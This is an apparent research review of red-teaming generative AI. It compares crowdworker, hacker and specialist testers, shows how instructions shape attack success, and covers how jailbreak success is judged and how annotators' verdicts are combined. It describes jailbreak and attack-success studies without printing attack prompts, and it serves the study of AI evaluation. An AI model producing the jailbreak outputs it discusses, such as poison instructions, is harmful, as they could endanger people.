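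Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Its members specialise in making AI systems fail, but they are often not experts in the subject of the output. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that in several operations the team relied on outside specialists to assess content that neither its members nor an AI model could evaluate. They found AI models good enough at judging outputs for simple tasks such as recognising hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and questions about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

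Some of what specialists find requires no specialist knowledge. OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4o sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice, which almost anyone would notice. Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias by generating 50 images from each prompt, such as "a secretary" or "a boss", and labelling the people's genders by hand. A crowdworker could have done the labelling. The team contributed the idea for the test and enough repetitions to distinguish a pattern from a coincidence, which most of the reports at DEF CON 2024 initially lacked.

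Specialists may be needed more in future. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models reason better about advanced subjects, people will need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an output is. They also expect that testers will have to work harder to provoke obvious harms. Non-experts would then be able to find and recognise fewer failures. But neither company's paper reports how often its specialists misjudged an output or overlooked a problem, so the advantage of expertise in this work remains a plausible assumption.

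### Comparing testers who did different jobs

| Exercise | Testers | What they looked for | Who judged success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 324 crowdworkers | Anything harmful | The testers themselves, with a review of 1,000 conversations | 38,961 attempts, about 35% rated successful |
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 hackers, students and others | 21 set tasks | Contest judges | 2,702 accepted submissions |
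| DEF CON, 2024 | 495 convention-goers | Systematic flaws in one model | A panel of researchers | 200 reports, most sent back at first |
| Singapore, 2024 | 54 experts | Cultural bias | Annotators with a guide | 1,335 successes |
| OpenAI, since 2022 | Outside specialists | Risks chosen for each model | Testers, then OpenAI | No total given |
| Microsoft, since 2021 | A professional red team | Security and safety problems | The team, with subject experts where needed | Over 80 operations |

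None of these exercises gave lay and expert testers the same task, models, time and judges, so they can't show which group finds more failures or recognises them more reliably. Comparing their success rates doesn't settle this either. In a 2025 security contest run by Gray Swan with the UK's AISI, about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) succeeded, but the targets, rules and definition of success all differed from Anthropic's.

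To compare these groups fairly, researchers could randomly assign crowdworkers, security professionals and subject specialists to the same models and topics. Judges who didn't know who wrote each report would then score all the conversations, including those the testers had considered failures. This would show separately who provoked more harmful outputs and who noticed them. Singapore's two rounds come closest to providing the participants for such a study.

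The exercises suggest how the groups' work tends to differ. Crowdworkers mostly tried to get offensive or obviously immoral replies, and hackers mostly tried to get past safeguards. Specialists investigated technical and cultural risks because the organisers had chosen them for that purpose. If OpenAI asked crowdworkers to test a model for errors in laboratory safety, they would presumably try, but they might not be able to judge the answers.

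Larger exercises didn't always cover more languages. The 2024 contest at DEF CON had nearly 500 participants but ended up restricted to English, while Singapore's 54 experts covered English and eight other languages. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch and found that safety training in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three. Singapore's exercise found frequent bias in regional languages, but the two findings are compatible. Microsoft tested different models, partly for their refusals and resistance to jailbreaks, and a model can reliably refuse dangerous requests in a language while repeating local stereotypes in it.

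Crowdworkers are cheap to employ. At $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation, Anthropic's entire collection would have cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000 in pay if all the workers had come from Mechanical Turk. Prizes at DEF CON 2024 averaged $37 per report. But these figures exclude the cost of reviewing the results. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each of the 200 reports to a small peer review. IMDA considers human testing and annotation so resource-intensive that it is looking for ways to automate them. Ahmad and colleagues warn that less wealthy organisations may be unable to afford OpenAI's kind of testing at scale. Using many inexperienced testers can therefore make failures cheaper to find but increase the cost of checking which ones are real.

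Automation could reduce some of the work of searching. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) explains that automatic methods easily produce many attacks but have tended to repeat known strategies or come up with new ones that don't work. People were better at supplying variety. However, OpenAI was already training models to produce more diverse attacks, and AI has improved greatly since then.

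Public red-teaming events can be worthwhile even if they find little that specialists would miss. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three such events. They see the events as a way for people to learn how AI systems fail, but object that the public gets to test systems companies have already built and has no direct say in those still under development.

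### How instructions steer the search

The organisers' instructions also influence what testers find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. It identified thirteen ways the instructions and surrounding arrangements differed. Four concern the text itself: how specific the topic is, how long the instructions are, whether they include examples and whether they define harm. The other nine are the testers' expertise, the system under attack, rules of conduct, the tester's role, how attempts are evaluated, the required format, limits on time or other resources, whether people work at the same time and what they receive for taking part.

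These arrangements varied so much that two exercises meant to test the same system for the same harm could have almost nothing in common. Instructions for automated testers ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words, and time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

Feffer and colleagues then measured the effects of instructions in an experiment with an AI attacker. They took five sets of instructions written for people, including Anthropic's, and had an AI model adapt them to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For example, the broadest instructions might mention only physical harm, the next level would specify loss of life, and the most detailed would name one particular way of causing it. The same AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions, and the researchers tried these on five models. Another AI model judged the replies. The researchers had 20,812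 results after discarding faulty ones.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad description of the harm | 18.3% |
| Moderately specific description | 16.1% |
| Very specific description | 17.3% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |

Attacks involving physical harm or harm to people's autonomy succeeded less often as the instructions became more specific, but for psychological harm the most specific instructions worked best. A precise target can help an attacker concentrate, but it can also point them towards something the model is especially well trained to refuse. Short and long instructions both worked better than medium-length ones.

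The evidence is stronger for specificity than for examples and definitions. The researchers varied specificity themselves, but the five original texts already differed in whether they included examples and definitions, so something else about those texts might explain the differences in results. The statistical evidence for definitions was also the weakest of the four effects.

Telling testers to look for a different kind of harm changed their odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, almost as much as the 1.31 for switching to a different model. When testers report few problems in some area, the reason may therefore be their instructions rather than the model's safety. Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing what the testers were told to do.

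No people took part in the experiment, and the researchers say it can't replace a study with human testers. Instructions probably steer people too. Anthropic's instructions to its crowdworkers suggested topics but didn't mention code, and the crowdworkers produced no attacks involving code. But the effects on people could differ in size and even in direction. A person given examples might copy them and stop looking for anything new, which would raise the success rate while narrowing the search.

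Definitions could also affect how people judge whether an attack worked. The experiment couldn't detect this because the same AI judge scored every reply by the same standard, so the instructions could change only what the attacker tried. Anthropic's crowdworkers had to choose their attacks and judge the results without a definition. With one, they might have tried fewer kinds of attack but agreed more often about which had worked.

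## Judging whether an output is harmful

Even with a definition of harm, raters usually have to make a value judgement to decide whether an output is harmful. They can check a chatbot's dates in a reference book, but people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether its joke about an ethnic group is harmful. The decision can also depend on technical facts that a layperson doesn't know.

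Jailbreaks often raise both problems. The teenager in the earlier example could see that the chatbot had explained how to make a poison, but couldn't tell whether the method would work. If it didn't, the chatbot would still have complied with a request for help making a poison, but nobody could poison anyone with its answer. Even a toxicologist would then have to make a value judgement about whether the answer was harmful.

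### What counts as a successful jailbreak

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) distinguish instruction compliance (whether the model did what the request asked) from harmful consequence (whether its output could cause harm). Of the 76 papers they reviewed on red teaming language models, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or relied on an AI model to judge the outputs. Only 13 papers used human annotators.

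These choices affect which harms a test can find. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate collections of test prompts. They argue that testers define what counts as harmful through the prompts, categories and measures they choose, rather than discovering it.

Wan and colleagues tested how much the criterion matters by applying eight automatic evaluators from the reviewed papers to the same 1,040 replies, which two older Meta models gave to jailbreak attempts. The paper's first author also labelled every reply and counted 48 as successful jailbreaks. The table compares four of the evaluators with those labels, using rates calculated from the paper's counts.

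| Evaluator | What it checks | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | Whether the reply lacks a refusal phrase | 85% | 2.7% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Whether the text is unsafe | 94% | 2.0% | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | Whether the reply is a clear case of what the request asked for | 56% | 0.6% | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Whether the reply, read without the request, fits a category of harm | 27% | 4.5% | 22% |

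All eight evaluators gave the same verdict on 928 replies, nearly all of them failed attacks. They disagreed on the other 112, which included most of the successful jailbreaks (39 of 48).

Some of this disagreement was error. For example, OpenAI Moderation flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. It also had no category for misinformation, which accounted for 23 of its 35 misses. In other cases, more than one verdict was reasonable. One model, asked for fake news, wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody.

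The choice of evaluator could reverse which of the two models looked safer. By the human labels, attacks succeeded against Llama 2 4.2% of the time and against Llama 3 5.0% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, which makes Llama 3 look safer, but OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which favours Llama 2. The success rate also depended on the cut-off. When an AI judge scored replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, but counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

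A single annotator produced the human labels, so the catch rates above measure agreement with one person's reading of one guideline. Wan and colleagues say other annotators might have labelled some replies differently, and they don't treat the labels as the truth. For requests about weapons or hacking, a reply counted as a success if it gave the steps, so the annotator didn't have to judge whether the steps would work. Fake news counted as a success only if it could plausibly do harm.

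Even with a written guideline, annotators sometimes lacked the knowledge to apply it. Wan and colleagues note that someone with programming experience can judge whether code would work but may find an invented claim about an unfamiliar country plausible. A layperson would have trouble judging either the code or the claim.

### STAR and the people an output targets

In January 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to improve both the search for harmful outputs and the judging of them (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024, *STAR*). In 8,360 conversations, 225 people in the United States tried to make a chatbot break a rule. The researchers paid participants for their time, so nobody had a reason to rush.

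Earlier exercises mostly let testers choose what to try. In STAR, a computer randomly filled in a template that told each tester which rule to attack, how aggressively, and what kind of everyday use to imitate, such as looking for information. Testers picked their own topic before starting. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group by race, gender or both, such as Black women.

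The researchers then compared the subjects of these conversations with those from Anthropic's crowdworkers and the 2023 DEF CON contest. As instructed, STAR's testers had mostly covered gender stereotypes and racism, followed by medicine. Many of Anthropic's crowdworkers had asked for help with malicious acts, and DEF CON contestants had often tried to get passwords or personal data. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions don't produce wider coverage than structured ones. However, the three exercises used different models and testers, and the comparison relied partly on looking at a map of the conversations. The comparison is stronger evidence that STAR's instructions controlled which subjects testers covered than that they broadened the range. None of the exercises closely matched the conversations that real users had flagged, which were most often about advice or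 computer code.

The researchers matched raters to the subject. Medical professionals judged conversations about medical rules, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. For hate speech and stereotypes, the researchers treated lived experience as a form of expertise and had members of the targeted group judge the conversations. One reason was that people tend to know the stereotypes about their own group. Another was that the people a remark targets arguably have the best claim to decide whether it is offensive. This second reason would hold even if they were no better than outsiders at spotting hate speech.

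To measure the effect of matching, the researchers also had outsiders rate some of these conversations. The table shows how often raters said the chatbot had probably or definitely broken the rule.

| Rule | Members of the targeted group | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |
| Both combined | 45% | 39% |

When the researchers analysed the rules separately, only the difference for hate speech was statistically significant. The size of the overall gap is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The outsiders' overall rate is reported as 39%, but as 30% in the running text. Even 39% is lower than their rate for either rule, which shouldn't happen if the combined figure covers the same ratings.

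STAR had no independent reference answers, so it can't show which group was right. Members of the targeted group might have recognised hate speech that outsiders missed, or they might have needed less evidence before flagging a conversation. The raters' written reasons suggest that the two groups also noticed different things. Group members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge something offensive the user said, and more likely to accept a reply because it contained a refusal or disclaimer. If the only difference were that group members had a lower threshold, they should have flagged more of everything. But STAR based these observations on a sample of conversations and did not report how large the differences were.

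### What the STAR raters argued about

Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. When their ratings differed by at least two points, a third person, the arbitrator, read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a new rating and explained it. The researchers kept all three ratings. Arbitrators had to meet the same matching requirements as the other raters.

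Most arbitrators partly agreed with each side. In one case, the chatbot told a user who complained of racism to remember that not all white women are racist. One rater thought the chatbot shouldn't have singled out white women. The arbitrator saw the rater's point but decided that the chatbot had acknowledged the user's experience while rejecting the stereotype, and so hadn't broken the rule.

Many disputes were about what the rule meant. The rule on hate speech forbade content that "promotes" hatred, and raters disagreed about whether a fictional story with racist characters did so. One rater defended a story in which two Asian girls face discrimination, because the girls overcome it. Others disagreed about whether a disclaimer excused a list of stereotypes, and about whether the tester was to blame for tricking the chatbot. The researchers could settle some of these disputes for future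 raters by rewriting the rule, but they would have to make a value judgement.

Agreement across all raters was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 on the full scale, not far from the low agreement in Anthropic's 2022 review. Weidinger and colleagues were impressed by the arbitrators' reasoning, but they didn't test whether other people would agree with the arbitrators' verdicts more than with the original ones, so they showed only that arbitration produces a record of why people disagreed.

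### Testers who are themselves the target

Lived experience might also help people provoke harmful outputs. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. These universities are known by the derogatory term *jibangdae*, and many Koreans consider their graduates less capable. Each participant had 45 minutes to get a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, to produce harmful content about people like themselves.

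Participants made 82 attempts and rated 52 of them (63%) as successful, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as failures. Many drew on discrimination they had experienced or seen, and some believed that outsiders could not have asked such probing questions. The study had no comparison group to test this belief. Participants who were more sensitive to bias reported more successes, but they judged their own attempts, so they may have been more likely to call a reply harmful.

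STAR randomly divided attacks on each group between members and outsiders. The chatbot broke the intended rule in 26% of attacks by members and 29% of attacks by outsiders. It broke at least one rule in 41% of attacks by members and 35% of attacks by outsiders. Neither difference was statistically significant. In STAR, belonging to the group affected how people judged outputs but had no clear effect on their ability to provoke rule-breaking ones. The tests covered race and gender in the United States, where most people probably know the common stereotypes. Members may have more of an advantage when the prejudice is one that outsiders know less about.

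The Korean participants often considered a chatbot complicit if it failed to challenge a prejudiced remark. In STAR, people outside the targeted group seemed more likely to object to this, so the two studies don't show that targets of prejudice judge harm in one consistent way. The Korean participants also struggled with replies that presented prejudice as statistical fact. Many found such replies upsetting but made themselves classify them as safe.

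The work increased participants' distress and negative emotions by about one standard deviation of the change in their scores, which is a large effect. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group's standing, though their personal self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions worrying enough for the researchers to recommend further support. One participant thought the chatbot had learned what others secretly believed, and said that "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me".

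The effects might have been worse without safeguards. The researchers excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, monitored participants for distress and arranged a break and a debriefing afterwards. They did not follow up with participants, so nobody knows how long the distress lasted. Without a control group, they also can't tell how much of it came from being the target rather than from reading abuse in general.

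Most participants nevertheless viewed the experience positively, and 14 wanted more time. Some felt proud of helping to protect others from biased AI. But Kim and colleagues also found that some participants began to accept the chatbot's claims about their group as true. Raters who come to believe a stereotype may stop flagging it.

### Psychiatrists disagree about harm as well

Trained professionals still have to make a value judgement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages from people with mental health problems. After practising together for 90 minutes, they rated each reply on eight five-point scales, including empathy and the severity of possible harm.

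Only about 27% of the variation in the psychiatrists' ratings reflected differences between the replies. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error. They disagreed most about replies to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, and least about ADHD. But even for suicidal thoughts, the average deviation was only 0.6 points. A percentage like this can be low when most outputs deserve similar scores, just as kappa can be low when failures are rare.

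The clearest disagreement was about whether a chatbot had made its limits plain. One psychiatrist scored 92% of replies as 2 on this scale, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. The disagreement was far too regular to be carelessness, since of the 170 replies that this psychiatrist scored as 4, the stricter one scored 163 as 2.

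Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values. If the scale had specified whether a reminder was necessary, much of the conflict could have been avoided, although somebody would still have had to decide that. They also argue that the stricter psychiatrist had a coherent outlook, citing ratings that showed more concern about harm. But they describe the scales inconsistently, first saying that 5 is the best score on every scale and then treating high scores for harm as the worst. If the first description is correct, the psychiatrist who was strictest about limits considered the replies the least harmful.

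### Ratings that change with the wording

The STAR researchers and Jafari and colleagues treat disagreement as information about what people value. This assumes that people have a settled view to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. Psychologists have found that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations are on their mind.

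Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent judgements in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. These people rated requests rather than outputs, but the judgement is similar. The researchers identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent except in wording. The same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different technical language.

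The researchers see the reactor ratings as a preference formed on the spot, but lack of knowledge is at least as plausible an explanation. The request rated 0 was worded in terms of maximising the reactor's power output, which could sound like ordinary engineering to a layperson. Someone can firmly oppose sabotaging reactors and still not recognise a request to do it. If so, it would be better to explain the request or ask an engineer than to discard the rater's opinion.

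Other inconsistencies are harder to explain this way. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, though judging a greeting takes no specialist knowledge. The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where someone's ratings of an identical reply differed by at least 15 points, and attributed 25 of them to the person having no real opinion. They selected these cases for being inconsistent, so that proportion can't be applied to ratings in general.

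Inconsistent raters could also change the overall verdict. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters rated requests an average of 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm ratings more lenient instead of averaging out.

The scale may partly explain this. A person who rates almost everything above 90 will rarely differ from their own earlier rating by 15 points, so they will look consistent even if they barely read the requests. Keeping only consistent raters would then favour people who flag nearly everything. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing or discounting inconsistent raters would produce better models.

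They also report that inconsistencies remained among people who had passed attention checks, and that traits such as age and political views did not predict who would be inconsistent. A developer therefore couldn't easily avoid the problem by screening raters for attention or choosing raters with different traits.

### Separating disagreement from noise

Researchers can estimate how much disagreement is noise by showing people some outputs twice. If everyone had the same views and made slips equally often, two people would disagree about as often as one person contradicted their own earlier verdict. Suppose two raters disagree on 30% of outputs, but each contradicts their own verdict on only 10%. Inconsistency alone can't explain the other 20 percentage points, so the raters probably have different standards or knowledge.

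Asking people to judge the same item twice tests their consistency only if they don't remember their earlier answers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reduced this problem by showing raters some pairs of texts again after a long delay, with the order of the texts reversed. The raters scored the similarity of each pair on a five-point scale, and gave exactly the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 repeats, depending on the kind of similarity. The study also included pairs of identical texts to check that raters were paying attention. Judgements of harm may well be less stable than judgements of similarity.

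Rewording an output without changing its meaning tests whether people are responding to its content. Someone who knows the subject should check that both versions mean the same thing, as the reactor example suggests. Written explanations like those in STAR can then help show why raters with stable judgments disagree.

| What the checks find | Likely explanation | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
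| Verdicts change when the same output appears again | Inattention or no settled view | Check attention, and allow "no opinion" |
| Verdicts are stable on repeats but change with the wording | A view formed on the spot, or failure to recognise the content | Explain the content or ask a specialist |
| Verdicts are stable, but raters explain the rule differently | An unclear rule | Rewrite the rule |
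| Verdicts are stable, and raters read the rule the same way but weigh the harm differently | A real difference in values or experience | Decide whose view should count, and report the split |

STAR could not check whether participants would judge the same conversation the same way twice, because none of them saw a conversation more than once. Some of the disagreement it found may have been noise. Noise is less likely to explain the gap between group members and outsiders on hate speech, since random slips wouldn't make one group consistently flag more than the other.

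Repeated checks cost money, but Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated items would be informative. These checks can't show that a stable verdict is correct, because a person may misread a rule the same way every time. Researchers can test the factual part of a verdict by including outputs that specialists have already examined, such as recipes known not to work. No answer key can settle the value judgement, so whoever runs the exercise has to choose whose judgement to follow. STAR used the judgement of the people targeted by the output.

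## Combining the judgements of several annotators

A single annotator often gets a verdict wrong, so researchers and developers usually collect verdicts from several annotators on each output and combine them (aggregation). When annotators disagree because they hold different values, counting votes can't show who is right. Aggregation can help a great deal with factual errors, but the usual rule, a majority vote, can discard the few correct flags that a subtle error receives.

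### The jury theorem and the promise of crowds

The mathematical case for majority voting is the jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a group votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer, each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and almost certain to be right in a very large one.

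Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another. All three will be right 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two will be right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority will be right 78.4% of the time. With nine judges, the majority will be right 90% of the time. But if each judge is right only 30% of the time, a majority of three will be right 21.6% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that further.

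In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) gave practical support for using crowds. They collected ten labels per item from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in five language tasks, and paid $25.82 for all 21,690 labels.

| Task | Ten workers combined | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 89.7% correct | Experts agreed with each other on 91–96% |
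| Which of two events came first? | 94% correct | None available |
| Which meaning of "president" does a text use? | 99.4% correct | Best automatic system, 98% |
| How similar are two words? | Correlation of 0.95 with earlier ratings | 0.96 in another study |
| How strongly does a headline express each emotion? | Average correlation of 0.67 with experts | 0.58 for a single expert |

Matching one expert at rating the emotions in headlines took four workers on average. Two were enough for sadness, but surprise took nine, and even ten workers fell slightly short of an expert on fear. In the "president" task, the workers disagreed with the answer key only once, on an item where the key was wrong.

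Snow and colleagues chose tasks they expected non-experts to find natural and easy to learn. The workers had everything they needed on the screen, and most could work out the right answer, so voting mainly removed individual workers' mistakes. But most readers may accept a false statement in a fluent medical answer, and voting would not correct that error.

### When a majority catches fewer errors than one person

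Suppose three judges each catch 30% of wrong outputs and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones, independently of each other. Each has a d′ of about 1.1, the same discrimination as the two flaggers in the earlier example. A majority flags an output if exactly two judges flag it or all three do:

majority catch rate = 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

majority false alarm rate = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

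Another possible rule is to flag whatever any one judge flags. An error then escapes only if all three judges miss it:

any-flag catch rate = 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%

any-flag false alarm rate = 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

The table applies these rates to 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

| | One judge | Majority of three | Any of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 100 | 30 | 22 | 66 |
| Sound outputs flagged, out of 900 | 45 | 7 | 128 |
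| Share of flags that are right | 40% | 77% | 34% |
| Accuracy over all 1,000 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 83.7% |

The majority is the most accurate of the three but misses the most errors. This is consistent with the jury theorem, since a more careful version of it requires competence in each possible situation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. In a trial, jurors must be right more often than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. The three judges here are each right 88.5% of the time overall, but they judge 95% of sound outputs correctly and only 30% of wrong ones. If many more judges like them voted, the majority would catch almost no errors, and its accuracy would settle at 90%, the same as approving everything. Similarly, a majority vote of Epping and colleagues' students missed more cancerous blood cells than the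 average student did.

Both rules distinguish wrong outputs from sound ones better than a single judge does, with a d′ of about 1.7 for the majority rule and 1.5 for the any-flag rule. They differ mainly in their threshold for flagging an output. The any-flag rule suits cases where a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary check, but its false alarms increase with every added judge. With ten such judges, it would catch 97% of errors and also flag 40% of sound outputs.

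### Judges who share the same mistakes

All these figures assume that the judges' mistakes are independent, which is rarely true. People can make the same mistakes without speaking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several causes that people may share, including evidence, concepts, methods, and distractions such as noise or heat. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's assumption of independence fails in arguably every courtroom, because the jurors' votes depend on the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors doesn't help. Similarly, a chatbot's convincing but invented statistic can mislead everyone who reads it.

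If the three judges above always missed the same errors, the any-flag rule would catch 30%, no more than one judge alone. A majority vote would also catch 30%, compared with 21.6% when the judges are independent. Independence lowers the majority's rate when most people miss an error, because the judges who miss it often outvote the one who notices it.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, often a surprisingly small number. A simple formula gives this effective number of judges. Averaging the verdicts of m independent judges divides the variance of their error by m. If there are n judges and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, averaging multiplies the variance by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n instead. The two panels are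 equally precise when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten judges with a correlation (r) of 0.4 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.4), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges can't raise the effective number above 1/r, which is 2.5 in this case.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine AI models that judged how pairs of sentences were related. On the main dataset, the average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with a predicted 94% or so for independent judges of the same quality. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges that compared pairs of answers, but even their unanimous verdict is equivalent to only about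 3.5 independent votes.

People seem to share fewer mistakes than AI models do. Kohli estimated that ten human labels on the same kinds of item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. But this estimate is probably too favourable to people, because Kohli sampled the labels from 100 annotators and used the majority verdict of those same annotators as the reference answer for each item. If most of them made the same mistake, it was counted as correct.

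### Giving better annotators more weight

A majority vote counts careful and careless annotators equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate how often each person errs without knowing the right answers. They developed the method for errors in patients' records, and it is now a standard tool for combining crowdworkers' labels. It can also be used when annotators label AI outputs as wrong or sound.

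1. Make a first guess about each output, such as the share of annotators who flagged it. If two of three did, the output starts with a 67% chance of being wrong.
2. Treat these guesses as correct, and use them to calculate the overall share of wrong outputs and each annotator's catch rate and false alarm rate. An output with a 67% chance of being wrong counts as two-thirds of a wrong output and one-third of a sound one.
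3. Use these rates to recalculate the chance that each output is wrong, giving more weight to annotators who seem more reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

*DawidSkene*, the documentation for the crowdsourcing company Toloka's version of the method, calls step 2 the M-step (for "maximization") and step 3 the E-step (for "expectation").

In step 3, a good annotator can overrule a majority. Suppose the method has estimated that 10% of outputs are wrong, that Ana flags 90% of wrong outputs and 5% of sound ones, and that Ben and Carl each flag 20% of wrong outputs and 10% of sound ones. Ana flags an output and the other two approve it, so a majority vote would approve it. Before the votes, the odds that the output was wrong were 1 to 9. Ana is 18 times as likely to flag a wrong output as a sound one (0.90/0.05), so her flag multiplies the odds by 18. Ben and Carl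 are almost as likely to approve a wrong output as a sound one, so each approval multiplies the odds by only 0.89 (0.80/0.90). The final odds are 1/9 × 18 × 0.89 × 0.89, or about 1.6 to 1, which is a 61% chance that the output is wrong.

In a variant of this method, Snow and colleagues estimated workers' reliability from items with known answers. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points when workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, and by 3.4 points when they judged the order of events.

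Weighting can't detect an error that everyone misses, because the method uses only the votes. If every annotator approves two outputs, one sound and one wrong, the method must give both the same probability of being wrong. In the earlier example with three equal judges, about 34 of the 806 outputs that nobody flagged are wrong. The method could estimate that roughly 4% of them are wrong, but it couldn't identify which ones.

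Even that estimate assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed. If all the annotators miss the same kind of error, the method counts those outputs as sound and overestimates everyone's catch rate. If several weak annotators make the same mistakes, it can also mistake their agreement for reliability and give less weight to the person who disagrees with them. Kohli found that with correlated AI judges, the method did slightly worse than a majority vote on one dataset (70.7% against 72.0%). At best, it closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

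The Dawid-Skene method may be more useful for choosing annotators. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) had 18 trained annotators compare AI answers, sentence by sentence, with reference texts. In the first round, two annotators labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, the researchers added two more, and then another two if necessary. The researchers then used the Dawid-Skene method to identify weak annotators and removed them before the second round.

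After training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, agreeing pairs should have been right at least 92% of the time, so the annotators probably found some of the same sentences difficult. Adding annotators only when a pair disagrees saves money, but it leaves the 11% of agreed verdicts that are wrong uncorrected.

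### Medical answers that most annotators approved

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) looked for errors that a first group of annotators had missed. They collected 541 chatbot answers to invented patients' questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. For 140 of the answers, they had instructed the chatbot to include a factual error. They split each answer at its line breaks into about eight sections.

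The 20 first-pass annotators included eight medical professionals, six students training for medical professions and six AI researchers. The students and researchers had to consult at least one source for each answer, but the professionals could rely on what they knew. Everyone rated the whole answer and then marked each section for false claims or a misleading degree of certainty, risk or urgency.

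At least two people reviewed each of 1,741 sections that contained claims. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 85% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.15 because nearly all this agreement was on approvals. Annotators unanimously approved 1,333 sections, disagreed about 402, and unanimously marked only six as wrong.

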